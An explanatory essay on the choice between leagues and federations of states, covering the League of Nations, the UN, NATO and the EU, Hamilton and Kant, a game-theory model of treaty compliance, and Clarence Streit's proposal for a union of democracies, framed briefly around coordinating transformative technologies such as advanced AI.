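# Federation or League: Partial Unions of States, the Risk of Rival Blocs, and the Coordination of Transformative Technologies

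## What is the difference between a league and a federation, and what lies between them?

States that face a common danger, such as war or a new weapon, can join in two basic ways. In a league, they remain separate powers, and the league acts through their governments and cannot compel them by its own means. In a federation, they create a central government whose law binds individuals directly. That government has a list of powers, and the member states keep the rest. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1920, was a league. The United States has been a federation since 1789.

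Political thinkers have long debated the choice between the two. In 1787, Alexander Hamilton defended the American Constitution by arguing that leagues cannot enforce their own decisions. A few years later, Immanuel Kant preferred a league of free states with no coercive power over its members. Governments and campaigners returned to the question after both world wars, especially in response to the atomic bomb. The question has now returned with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), as the United States and China gather separate groups of states around the technology.

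### From alliance to world state

An alliance is a promise between states to help one another in war, usually against attack from outside. It needs no common institutions and can leave each member a good deal of freedom. NATO, the alliance of North American and European states, is an example. Under Article 5 of its *North Atlantic Treaty*, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary".

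A league also has rules for how its members treat each other, which is why people have hoped that leagues could prevent wars as well as win them. The members of the League of Nations, for instance, agreed in its founding Covenant to take their serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the outcome before going to war.

A confederation is a league with permanent common organs, such as an assembly and a secretariat. Strictly speaking, then, the League of Nations was a confederation, and so is the United Nations (UN). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists six typical marks of the type, though a given confederation need not have them all:

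- members may legally leave;
- the centre has only the authority that members delegate to it;
- members can veto its decisions on many issues;
- those decisions bind member states but not citizens directly;
- the centre has no taxes or voters of its own;
- members do not give up authority permanently.

In a federation, by contrast, both levels of government are elected by the citizens and act directly on them, and neither level can change the division of powers alone. The early United States changed from a league to a federation. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the thirteen states ratified in 1781, the laws of Congress applied only to the states, and there was no supreme court or independently elected executive. As Joseph Baratta's *The Politics of World Federation* recounts, the Constitution of 1787 created a national government with few powers, but its laws applied to individuals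 as well as states. Americans became citizens of both their state and the union.

A unitary world state would go further still. The central legislature of a unitary state can take back at will any authority it has given its regions, so under a unitary world government France or India would survive only as a district, for as long as the centre allowed. Critics of world federation often have such a state in mind, but hardly anyone has proposed one. Baratta, a historian of the world federalist movement, knew of no historical figure who had, although H. G. Wells imagined a federal centre so strong that the difference would have been small.

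Intermediate designs between a league and a federation have some federal powers, such as majority voting or a binding court, but no full federal government. The European Union (EU) is the main current example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a hybrid. Its members may leave, and it holds only the powers they have delegated, as in a confederation. But many of its laws bind people and companies directly, and voters have elected its parliament since 1979. Lawyers have long found such mixtures awkward. In the seventeenth century, Samuel Pufendorf held that sovereign states could form at most a confederation that decided by unanimity, and that majority rule turned it into an "irregular system" closer to a state.

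### Five features on which designs differ

Because the line between a league and a federation is blurry, it is more useful to describe any union by who may join, whether its rules bind governments or individuals, how it votes, who enforces its decisions, and whether members can leave.

Entry rules can be looser or tighter than a union's purpose suggests. The Charter of the United Nations opens membership to all "peace-loving" states, but an applicant needs a recommendation from the Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can block it. The EU is selective by design. Under Article 49 of its founding treaty, as published by the European Union (2016), an applicant must be a European state that respects the Union's values, including democracy, and every existing member must agree.

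Voting rules range from unanimity to simple majority. NATO takes no votes. Its members consult until they reach a decision that all can accept, which NATO (2023) describes as its sole basis for decisions since 1949. The treaty requires unanimity only for admitting new members, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO’s decision process has an Achilles’ heel*, so the 32 allies make all other decisions this way by custom. A qualified majority is a threshold above half the votes but below unanimity, often with votes weighted by population or contribution. In the EU, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a law needs the support of 55% of member states (15 of 27) that together hold 65% of the population. Some plans for a world legislature weight votes more steeply. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers who drafted a reform of the UN in the 1950s,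 would have given 30 votes each to the United States, the Soviet Union, China and India, and one each to the smallest states.

The League and the UN differ most in enforcement. If a League member went to war in breach of the Covenant, the other members had a duty to cut off trade with it, but the League's Council could only recommend what troops each should send. The UN Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, and UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. But the Security Council has no army. Article 43 of the Charter provides for agreements under which states would make forces available to it, but no state has ever concluded one.

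The European Union has had an explicit exit clause since 2009, which Britain used to leave. The UN Charter does not mention withdrawal, but Indonesia withdrew in 1965 and returned the next year. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that no state could secede on its own, after the Civil War had settled the question in practice.

| Union | Who may join | Whom its rules bind | How it decides | Who enforces | Can members leave? |
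|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations (1920–1946) | Self-governing states that win two-thirds of the Assembly | Governments | Unanimity, except on procedure and a few other matters | Member governments, by trade sanctions and any forces they choose to send | Yes, on two years' notice |
| United Nations | "Peace-loving" states that the Security Council and two-thirds of the Assembly accept | Governments | Assembly: one vote per state, mostly on recommendations. Security Council: nine of 15 votes, with five vetoes | Member governments, at the Security Council's call | No exit clause |
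| NATO | European states that all members agree to invite | Governments | Consensus | No one; each ally judges its own duty | Yes, on one year's notice |
| European Union | European democracies that all members accept | Governments and, through many laws, individuals | Qualified majority for about 80% of laws; unanimity on the most sensitive matters | National authorities, under a common court that can fine states | Yes, after two years at most unless all agree to extend |
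| United States | States that Congress admits | Individuals as well as states | Majorities in two elected chambers, with a presidential veto that two-thirds of each can override | Federal courts and federal officers | No |

### One ban under four sets of rules

Suppose a union of 27 members is considering a ban on a technology whose accidents could kill people far away. Twenty-six governments are in favour. One large state, with a fifth of the union's population and most of the laboratories working on the technology, objects.

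Under unanimity the ban fails. The 26 can weaken the text until the objector accepts it, or they can sign a ban among themselves, which leaves the most important laboratories running. *A History of Global Governance* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) concludes that the League's unanimity rule weakened it from the start by giving every member a veto. A league may also need consent more than once. Under Article 8 of the Covenant, the League's Council could draw up plans for limits on armaments, but the limits took effect only when the governments adopted them.

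Under a great-power veto, an objector with a permanent seat on the Security Council can block the ban, just as any state could under unanimity. An objector without a permanent seat can be outvoted, however large its population, and is then legally bound to comply. A permanent member that accepted the ban and later broke it could also veto its own punishment, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions or force.

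Under the EU's qualified majority rule, the ban passes easily. The objecting state could not block it alone, even with 40% of the population, because a blocking minority must include at least four states. It would need either three allies who, together with it, held more than 35% of the population, or twelve allies of any size.

After the vote, the laboratories must still be closed, and under national enforcement the inspectors, police and judges responsible work for the government that opposed the ban. If that government does nothing, the union can act against it only through the legal steps set out in the European Commission's *Infringement procedure*. The Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, usually allowing two months for each reply. It can then take the case to the EU's Court of Justice. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission can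 return to the court and ask for a fine.

Most cases end before they reach the court, but a determined government can hold out for years, as Hungary did over asylum. The court ruled against Hungary in December 2020. In June 2024 it ordered the country to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for every further day of delay, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asylum policy* (2024). Hungary refused to pay, and that September the EU began to take the money out of funds it owed the country, according to ABC News' *Hungary refuses to pay fines for breaking EU asylum rules*. In December 2026, some 900 days after the order, Euronews' *Hungria prestes a chegar a acordo com Bruxelas* (2026) reported that the two sides were close to a deal to end the daily fine. The EU could make defiance expensive, but six years after the first judgment it was still negotiating. That pace may be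 tolerable for many kinds of law, but it would be too slow for dealing with a laboratory that could cause an irreversible accident within months.

A federation can enforce the ban without the consent of the objecting state's government. The federal legislature passes the ban over the votes of that state's representatives, and the ban applies directly to the people and companies that run the laboratories. Federal inspectors visit them, federal prosecutors charge anyone who violates the ban, and a federal court hears the case. The state's government can sue, for example by arguing that the constitution does not list control of this technology among the federal powers, and if it wins, the court strikes down the ban. But a whole state, with its officials and armed men, may still resist. Eleven American states did so in 1861, and the federal government brought them back only by war.

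### How strong, and how many?

The example depended on how much power the union had. People often confuse this with how many states belong to it. "World government", for instance, suggests a body that is both strong and universal, while "alliance" suggests one that is neither. But a union can be strong or weak whether it includes every state or only some.

NATO is weak and partial because it cannot compel its members and leaves out most of the world. The UN is also weak, but nearly universal. Clarence Streit, an American journalist, proposed a strong but partial union in *Union Now* (1939). He called for a federal union of the Atlantic democracies that would have wide powers from the outset and admit other countries as they became democratic. A 1949 resolution sponsored by 111 members of the US House of Representatives proposed a union both strong and universal. Its text, which Lopez-Claros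 and colleagues reprint, called for the UN to develop into "a world federation open to all nations", but Congress never adopted it.

A union's strength depends on both how many powers it has and whether it can enforce them. Clark wanted a universal federation with real authority over armaments and little else, because he thought nations would accept no more at first. A committee at the University of Chicago, which published a draft world constitution in 1948, thought a government with security powers alone would be a world police state. Its draft also proposed a universal federation, but included powers over taxes, money, trade and migration.

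Three disputes run through the writing on such unions. The first is whether an association that depends on its members' consent can control a grave danger, or whether that takes law that courts can enforce against individuals. The second is whether to limit membership to democracies. They may find it easier to agree on common rules, but the states they leave out may see the union as a threat and organise against it. The third is whether a limited union can gain powers and members step by step, as the EU has done, or whether federation requires a single founding act, like the convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787.

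## Why do federalists say that leagues fail, and how do defenders of leagues reply?

The classic case against leagues is in the Federalist Papers, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay began publishing in newspapers in October 1787 to persuade New York to ratify the new American Constitution. In numbers 15 and 16, Hamilton argued that a union which gives orders to governments must eventually either fight its own members or let them do as they please. World federalists took up the argument after 1945. In *The Politics of World Federation*, Baratta finds the same fault in the UN Charter that Hamilton found in the Articles of Confederation.

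### Hamilton's argument

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could tell each state how much money and how many soldiers to contribute, but it could not tax or enlist citizens itself. Its demands were legally binding on the states, but Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 15* that in practice they were "mere recommendations". He argued that a command is law only if disobedience carries a penalty, and that only courts or armies can impose one. Courts and their officers can punish a person, but if a state ignores a court's judgment, only an army can enforce it. A union that legislates for states must therefore treat a breach as a cause for war or let it pass.

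Hamilton thought it naive to expect that states would still comply because they all need the union. He argued that members of a public body share the blame for a bad decision, so each worries less about reputation than a person acting alone would. People who hold power also resent anyone who tries to control them. Each state government would judge a measure by its own local interests, knowing little about the needs of the whole, and all thirteen would have to reach the same decision separately. By his account, the union's decay began when some states paid less than others. Those that had paid more then asked why they should carry more than their share, and they cut back too.

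Three days later Hamilton, in *The Federalist 16*, described two ways in which such a union could end. If Congress used force, it would rarely face a single defaulter, because other states that had fallen behind would join the defence. A large state could also win over its neighbours or find help abroad. The first such war would probably break up the union, an outcome Hamilton called its violent death. He thought the union was more likely to end quietly, as states stopped paying. Those that had paid would not want to fight neighbours that had not, and would find it easier to stop paying too. They also could not be sure which states deserved punishment, since a state unwilling to pay could always claim that it was unable to.

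Hamilton's remedy was for the union to act on citizens directly, through its own courts and officers. One could object that a hostile state would obstruct those officers, and the union would again have to use force. Hamilton answered by distinguishing inaction from open resistance. In a league, a state can defeat a measure by doing nothing, or by passing a law that only looks like compliance. In a federation, the measure takes effect without the state's help, so leaders who want to stop it must openly break the constitution and defy the courts and probably many of their own voters. Hamilton conceded that civil war would still be possible, because no government can always prevent a feud that spreads through a whole nation.

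The argument against leagues is narrower than some federalists have made it. Hamilton saw nothing absurd in a league for a defined purpose, with a treaty that settles every detail in advance, including time, place and quantities. Such treaties depend on good faith, and he noted that the European alliances of the early eighteenth century had broken almost as soon as governments formed them. But he objected mainly to leagues that claim an open-ended power to command.

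Hamilton's choice between courts and armies also leaves out money. A union that greatly benefits its members can punish them by withholding those benefits, as the EU did with Hungary's funds. This works as long as a member values the benefits more than what it gains by breaking the rules. But the EU is only a partial counterexample, because much of its law binds individuals, as Hamilton recommended.

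### Manchuria and Ethiopia

The problem arose before the League of Nations first met. Lopez-Claros and colleagues recount that William Borah, an American senator, warned that enforcing the Covenant would lead quickly to war and turn the United States into the world's policeman. Hamilton had made much the same point about coercing states, but Borah drew the opposite conclusion, that the League should rely on public opinion and voluntary compliance. In March 1920 the Covenant fell seven votes short in the Senate, and the United States never joined.

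On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, in north-east China, blamed Chinese soldiers, and used the explosion as a pretext to seize the region. China appealed to the League. In October its Council voted 13 to 1 for Japan to withdraw its troops, but Japan cast the vote against, and because the Council's rules required unanimity, the resolution had no legal force. The Council then sent a commission of inquiry, but by the time it reported in the autumn of 1932, Japan had set up a client state in Manchuria. When the Assembly condemned the seizure in February 1933, with only Japan voting against, Japan announced that it would leave the League. The other members never applied the trade sanctions that the Covenant provided for.

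Ethiopia was a harder case for defenders of the League, because this time its members did act. Italy invaded in October 1935. Within days, some fifty governments agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and from November they began to ban imports from Italy, as well as arms sales and loans to it. But they did not ban oil exports, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany and feared a war in the Mediterranean. Lopez-Claros and colleagues point out that the Council also had to ask whether the United States would respect the sanctions or profit by undermining them. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

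Neither the Manchurian nor the Ethiopian crisis led to a war between the League and one of its members. Both look like the gradual failure Hamilton had predicted, in which members protect their own interests and the rules lapse. It is less clear that the League's form was to blame. Lopez-Claros and colleagues blame its weak rules and, above all, its members' nationalism and militarism, and they reject the common view that it failed because the United States stayed out. The need for unanimity mattered over Manchuria, but it can't explain the failure over Ethiopia, where nearly all members agreed but few were willing to make sacrifices. Even in Britain, where support for the League was strong, an unofficial ballot in 1934–35 found 11 million people in favour of staying in it but only about 7 million in favour of using military force against aggression.

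If nationalism was the real cause, the record is a problem for federalists too, since the same governments would hardly have agreed to a federation. A federal court's orders would not have stopped the Japanese army either. A world federation could have protected Manchuria only if it had already disarmed its members or had stronger forces of its own. Hamilton's remedy, law that binds individuals, works well when a state is slow to comply, but when a state has a large army and is ready to use it, the remedy works only if the union has the power to defeat that army.

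### Kant's league of free states

Immanuel Kant defended a league even though he accepted that it cannot compel its members. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant (1795) compared states to people who live without law and endanger their neighbors simply by living near them. He argued that such people ought to accept common laws that someone can enforce, and that by the same reasoning states ought to form a "state of peoples" that would grow until it included everyone. Because states do not want this, he proposed a "negative surrogate", a lasting and expanding association that prevents war. English translations often call this association a federation, but it is a league in the sense used here because its members would not submit to public laws or coercion.

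Kant expected that if a powerful and enlightened people made itself a republic, the league would grow around it as other states joined. He thought republics would tend to keep the peace because citizens who must fight in a war and pay for it will think hard before starting one, whereas a monarch can go to war without giving up even his hunts and feasts. Even so, Kant admitted that hostility could break out again at any time.

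Many readers have seen this as a retreat, in which Kant gives up what is right because it is unpopular. Pauline Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that he kept the world federation as his goal and objected only to forcing states into it. Kant thought that people without law gain by entering a state, even under compulsion, because a bad legal order is better than none. But states already have law at home, so a group of powers that forced others to join could destroy rights their citizens had already won. Even if it removed a tyrant, it would deny the citizens the choice of which union to live under. Kleingeld contrasts Kant's position with a 1988 proposal by Thomas Carson, under which the great powers, or the nuclear powers, could agree on a world state and compel everyone else to join.

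On Kleingeld's reading of Kant, the league prepares the way for the federation. It gives governments a permanent place to bring complaints and seek arbitration. With fewer wars, they have more money and attention for reform at home, and the reformed states are less likely to start wars. Once their peoples agree on basic principles, they can choose a federation freely. They would still need one, because well-meaning states can disagree about what justice requires, and somebody must have the authority to settle the matter. Kleingeld thinks Kant favoured a coercive federation in 1784 and later changed his mind, while Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, defends a voluntary reading of the 1784 essay as well.

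The best-known objection came in 1800, soon after Kant's essay, from the Prussian writer Friedrich Gentz. He argued that states keep a voluntary treaty only while none of them has both the will and the power to break it, and that under those conditions there would be peace without it. Kleingeld replies that critics count the wars that leagues failed to stop and forget those that they prevented, shortened or delayed. The League of Nations had such successes. In October 1925, for example, Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a border shooting. The League's Council told Greece to withdraw, and Greece did so and paid compensation. But Greece was a small state and the great powers were united against it. Hamilton had observed that confederacies rarely tried force except against their weaker members.

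Kleingeld's reply works well for dangers that leave states time to learn. Kant once supposed that reaching a world federation might take thousands of years, and he gave no test for when states would be ready to move on from the league. A league that prevents nine wars out of ten does an enormous amount of good, but one that prevented nine out of ten uses of a technology that could do irreversible global harm might only postpone the disaster.

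### Does a world government need a world community?

After 1945, American realists such as the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made some of the strongest criticisms of world federation, doubting that anyone could build it. Niebuhr (1942) had already divided plans for the post-war world into idealist ones, which called for a single global government, and realist ones, whose supporters doubted that it was possible. The atomic bomb then made the idealists' case more urgent. In his 1946 essay "The Myth of World Government", which Lovin discusses in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr objected to the idea that people create a community by signing a contract. He wrote that every community had held together for a long time before it tried to remake itself by design, and that the world as a whole had no such history. He also noticed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly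 anti-Russian.

In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), Niebuhr argued that nobody can create a government by decree, and that a government can do only a limited amount to unite a divided people. He did not think fear of mutual destruction would unite peoples either. They had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had united because they feared each other. If he was right, fear of a dangerous technology is a weak basis for a universal union, because each state mainly fears other states having it.

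Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist, made a similar case in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). Borrowing three questions from John Stuart Mill, he asked whether people would accept a world government, do what was necessary to keep it in being, and do what it required of them. He answered no to all three. He also disagreed with the federalists about American history, arguing that the Americans of 1787 already formed a community, with a common language and a war of independence behind them, and that the Constitution gave that community a better government. Morgenthau agreed that lasting peace required a world state, but he thought a world community had to come first.

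One federalist answer is that government helps to create community. Hamilton wanted the union to deal directly with the "hopes and fears of individuals" because he thought this would win their loyalty, which a distant congress of states could not do. Another is that Mill's questions are about willingness, and people may be willing to obey a common authority on one subject, such as weapons, without forming a single society. The American churchman Richard Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, treated government and community as goals that Christians should pursue together. Clarence Streit, who also drew on the American example, avoided much of the difficulty by starting with democracies only.

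American history does not settle the argument. The states had a great deal in common in 1787 and were still at war with each other within 75 years, but without those common ties the federation might never have started. Philosophers are divided too. Jürgen Habermas called in 1995 for a stronger, democratic UN with powers of coercion, but later concluded that a world federation could never last because humanity lacks a shared political identity. Kleingeld thinks he should have left open whether it could.

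Around 1960, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the realists Niebuhr and Morgenthau both concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because they had always argued that a world state was out of reach, and that argument is no evidence that a league would be enough.

The other great fear is that a world government would be too powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes two forms of this objection. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, warned of a tyranny that nobody could escape and of endless civil wars to resist it. The philosopher Michael Walzer feared that a strong world government would wipe out distinct cultures. Opponents of world federation also often quote Kant's phrase "soulless despotism", but Kleingeld shows that Kant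 meant an empire in which one state absorbs the others, not a federation that states join freely.

Federalists reply that they want a government limited to listed powers, with courts that can strike down its acts. In *Federalist* 17, Hamilton saw no reason why national officials would be tempted to take over the states' local business. That now looks too confident, given how far the American federal government has grown. He had a better safeguard in *Federalist* 16, where he allowed that states might resist a tyrannical federal government. But a world federation strong enough to have stopped Japan in 1931 would have to disarm its members or outmatch them, which would weaken their power to resist. Its opponents would also have no foreign country to flee to. No constitution can entirely remove the conflict between giving a federation enough force to restrain its members and leaving them able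 to resist it, but a constitution can divide control of the federal forces and make them hard to use without broad agreement.

### When can promises hold without a government?

Game theory helps show when a league could work without coercion. Suppose two states have agreed not to build a weapon. In each round, say a year, each state either complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets a payoff of R = 3. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. If only one cheats, it gets T = 5, the temptation payoff, and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating.

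Repetition can change the result. Let each state comply until the other cheats, and then cheat forever in return. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that a government gives to a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls if the government is impatient or thinks the agreement may end soon for other reasons. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T this year and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

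δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government that values next year at least half as much as this year will keep its promise, even without a court or army to enforce it.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when the other side takes longer to notice cheating. If the cheater collects T for n years before retaliation begins, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). For three years, the threshold for δ is the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. A larger gain from cheating also makes cooperation harder. If one breach wins nearly everything, so that T is 20, the threshold is 17/19, or about 0.89, even when the other side retaliates the next year.

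| Case | Temptation (T) | Years of gain before retaliation | Lowest δ at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach, seen quickly | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary breach, hidden | 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Very large prize, seen quickly | 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Very large prize, hidden | 20 | 3 | 0.96 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.85 would keep its word in the first two cases and break it in the last two. The difference comes from the technology and the inspections, not from the government's honesty.

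Even a threshold of 0.96 may be too low for a technology that gives its first user a lasting advantage. The calculation assumes that retaliation after the breach reduces the cheater's yearly payoff to P, but a state with a decisive lead might be able to ignore or prevent retaliation. If the cheater instead receives W each year, the threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − W). With T back at 5 and W at 2, it is 0.67. When W reaches 3, which is what the state would have received by complying, no government is patient enough for the promise to hold, because a state that cheats gains immediately and loses nothing later.

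For such a technology, a league that waits for a breach and then punishes it is likely to fail. A league would need inspectors who can detect preparations while the other members can still respond. It could also share the benefits, so that a state has less to gain by cheating. Not every powerful technology is like this. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and when rivals can catch up quickly, retaliation is still partly effective.

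Courts can also deter cheating. If the expected penalty is at least T − R, even a government that cares nothing about the future gains nothing by cheating. The penalty must be at least 2 in the ordinary case and 17 when T is 20, and a large enough fine on a great power is hard to imagine. But the engineers and managers who would carry out the breach would not receive the whole gain, so a few years in prison may deter them even when no sanction would deter their state. This is perhaps the best modern argument for Hamilton's remedy, although it works only if federal officers can reach those people before the project succeeds and their own government does not protect them.

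The model leaves out several problems. With many states instead of two, each would rather leave the punishment of a cheat to others, which is how Hamilton expected a confederacy to decay. Under permanent retaliation, one false alarm can end cooperation for good. Punishing for a while and then forgiving makes cooperation more likely to survive a mistake, but it deters cheating less. The threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe, because both sides would gain by making peace.

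The threshold also does not depend on what happens to the state that complies while the other cheats. A real government may fear that outcome most, and it may cheat first to protect itself if it doubts the other side's patience. Mutual cheating is stable at every discount factor, so a high discount factor makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two patient states can still end up in an arms race because each expects the other to cheat. A league has no power to punish, but it can help by defining what counts as a breach, publishing what inspectors find and giving governments a place to explain themselves before anyone retaliates.

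## Should a union begin with democracies or with everyone?

Clarence Streit began covering the League of Nations for the *New York Times* in 1929, and came to think that its founders had been wrong to build a league rather than a federation and to try to bring in nearly every state at once. In *Union Now*, Streit (1939) proposed a federation that would begin with fifteen democracies and grow until it covered the world. Other federalists argued that a union of some states could look like a war alliance to the rest, so a federation meant to end war had to be open to every state from its first day.

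### Fifteen founders

Streit's fifteen were the United States, Britain and France; five other members of the British Commonwealth (Ireland, Canada, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand); four Nordic countries (Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark); and Switzerland, Belgium and the Netherlands. They would share a citizenship, a defence force, a customs-free market, a currency and a postal and communications system. Each country would keep control of everything else, including whether to be a monarchy or a republic and how capitalist or socialist to be. Other democracies could join by a simple majority vote if they guaranteed a minimum bill of rights, and their citizens would have the same rights as the founders' citizens.

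Streit wanted between twelve and twenty founders because he thought agreeing on a constitution would be the hardest step, and each extra government was one more that had to consent. He wanted the founders to be democracies because they already shared an idea of what government is for and were on good terms. No two of the fifteen he proposed had fought each other since the Belgian-Dutch war of 1830, and 73% of their exports went to one another. He admired Spain and Czechoslovakia but left them out because he feared that, with them included, other democracies would expect to be at war the day after joining. The Spectator (1939) doubted that a scheme designed for thirteen colonies with three million people would suit populous countries scattered over four continents.

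The plan relied on the founders' combined strength to keep the peace. Streit thought a balance of power was the least stable arrangement, since each side must keep trying to tip it. A town doesn't keep order by making its police and gangsters equally strong. He wanted an "unbalance of power" so large that no government would think of attacking, and he used League of Nations statistics to show that the democracies already had it.

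| Share of world total, 1937 (%) | Fifteen democracies | Germany, Italy and Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, with colonies | 43.1 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Oil production | 66.0 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| Steel production | 60.6 | 21.4 | 13.1 |
| Coal production | 65.0 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Merchant shipping | 70.1 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Known gold reserves | 89.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Streit's figures for weapons were much less reliable. His table of armed strength gave the fifteen democracies $3.3 billion a year in defence spending, against $1.3 billion for Germany, Italy and Japan. But in a note to the table he added newer figures from December 1938, which put German spending at $4.4 billion, more than ten times the amount in the table. The newer figures raised the totals to about $6.1 billion for the three autocracies and about $3.7 billion for the democracies. The comparison is rough, because the German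 total included new arms factories and the Japanese total included the war in China. Streit did not think the newer figures changed the picture, and he compared the autocracies to poker players who had put most of their money on the table while the democracies kept theirs in their pockets.

That would deter a government that expected a long war, but Streit himself described dictators as gamblers who hoped to win quickly. In 1941 Japan's leaders knew that the United States could outproduce them many times over, and they attacked anyway. Streit could fairly answer that they were attacking one democracy among several, not a union with a single army. So the war never tested his claim, but it did show that industrial potential alone is a weak deterrent.

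### Would the union provoke a rival alliance?

Streit took this danger seriously. Some people wanted to begin with only the English-speaking countries, but he objected that such a union would seem exclusive, alarm the democracies it left out and "encourage hostile combinations".

Streit gave several reasons why his own union would not do the same. He argued that a counter-alliance would be hopeless, because even if the Soviet Union joined Germany, Italy and Japan, the four together would have less than a quarter of the world total on 21 of his 30 measures of power. He also thought that a clear promise of unlimited, peaceful growth "would serve the nucleus far better than doubling its army", because states outside could hope to join and would not feel that the founders had judged them inferior. Finally, he wanted the union to be a good neighbour. It would not launch a crusade against dictatorship,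 and it would be especially careful with the Soviet Union, since hostility might push that country towards the other three.

His last reason was that the union would give the dictators more to fear at home, because Germans, Italians and Japanese would see that they could enjoy its wealth and security if they overthrew their rulers. Streit asked whether this might drive the rulers to war to save themselves. He answered that if a ruler armed his people for a hopeless war, they would use the weapons to revolt.

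This is the weakest part of Streit's case. He offered membership to peoples, but governments decide whether to arm and with whom to ally. A dictator could join only by giving up power, so he would see the union's promised growth as a threat to replace him. Streit's answer also depends on the dictator seeing that war is hopeless and on his subjects blaming him rather than the union. Streit correctly predicted, however, that the three enemy peoples could be among the first to join the democracies. Italy was a founding member of NATO in 1949 and West Germany joined in 1955, but only after a world war had removed their dictators.

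The plan also changed with the threat. By July 1940 Germany had overrun Denmark, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and France. Time's *Union Now* reported a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Streit proposed an immediate union of the United States and the "six British democracies". He had warned against such an English-speaking union the year before. The chemist Pauling (1940), who described the plan that month, listed the seats in its provisional congress: 27 for the United States, 11 for Britain, three each for Canada and Australia, and two each for Ireland, South Africa and New Zealand. The Americans would have had a majority of the 50 seats. The congress could have made war and alliances, so Germany would probably have seen the union as aimed at it.

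### The people Streit left out of the vote

George Orwell reviewed Streit's *Union Now* in July 1939 for the *Adelphi*, a British literary magazine. Orwell thought most talk about the democracies silently assumed that their colonial subjects did not count, and the review's title used a racial slur to state that assumption. He began by charging that left-wing politics in a rich imperial country are always partly "humbug", because campaigners demand changes that they do not really want and that would lower their own standard of living. He thought Streit was a decent man with a limited view, who had listed the British and French empires as democracies without looking at who lived in them.

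Streit's tables support the complaint. The fifteen founders had 280 million people without their colonies and 914 million with them. For South Africa, the smaller total included only the 1.9 million white inhabitants out of 10 million people. India had more people than all fifteen founders, yet Orwell noted that the book gave it a page and a half, mainly to explain why its status should not change yet. The union would have drawn on the colonies' resources without giving their inhabitants a vote. In Orwell's view, the empires would simply be "receiving fresh police forces", backed by American strength. He asked what good it would do to bring down Hitler in order to stabilise something far bigger and, in its own way, just as bad.

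Streit wanted the colonies to seek membership eventually, and he cited an American precedent for making them wait. He argued that the founders of 1787 could not have formed a union if they had insisted on ending slavery, but that the union later extended its principle of equality to the people it had first left out. The precedent is not reassuring, because the American Constitution protected slavery for more than seventy years and it took a civil war to end the practice. A union that postpones the rights of some inhabitants also strengthens the people who deny them those rights.

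Orwell's objection also affects the argument about deterrence. Streit counted the colonies' people, rubber and tin as part of the union's overwhelming power, although the colonial people's loyalty was doubtful. Without colonies, the fifteen democracies had only about one and a half times the population of the three autocracies. By the mid-1960s most of the colonies had become independent, and many of the new states declined to side with either the United States or the Soviet Union.

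### A federation of everyone

The first organised campaign for a universal federation predated Streit's book. Rosika Schwimmer, a Hungarian-born feminist and pacifist, and her American colleague Lola Maverick Lloyd founded the Campaign for World Government in 1937. *Chaos, War, Or A New World Order* (Lloyd and Schwimmer, 1937) called for an "All-Inclusive, Non-Military, Democratic Federation of Nations". They wanted a world constitutional convention and, according to the history *Campaign for World Government*, a government that would represent the world's people directly rather than its states.

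Like Streit, they wanted a federation of individuals, but unlike him, they wanted it to include every state and have no army. They attacked his plan in the Campaign for World Government's *Union now for peace or war?* (1941), whose subtitle refers to "the danger in the plan of Clarence Streit". Their federation would have given nobody a reason to arm against it, but it would also have had no means of stopping an army like the one Japan sent into Manchuria. It would also have needed the consent of the German, Italian and Japanese governments, which had all announced by the end of 1937 that they were leaving even the League.

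After Hiroshima, a much larger movement took up the universal plan. Five American groups met in North Carolina in February 1947 and formed the United World Federalists, which wanted to turn the UN into a federation of all nations with only the powers it needed to prevent war. According to Yoder's *The United World Federalists*, the organisation grew from about 18,000 members to 45,000 in 720 local chapters by 1949. Sixteen state legislatures had passed resolutions in favour of world federation by 1948, and that autumn Connecticut voters approved the idea by 130,548 to 11,467.

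Streit's movement had far less support than the idea of a union with everyone, but it was still substantial. His organisation, Federal Union, was founded in July 1939. According to Time, it had 60 American chapters at one point, with 60 more on the way, while its British counterpart had 250 chapters and 10,000 members.

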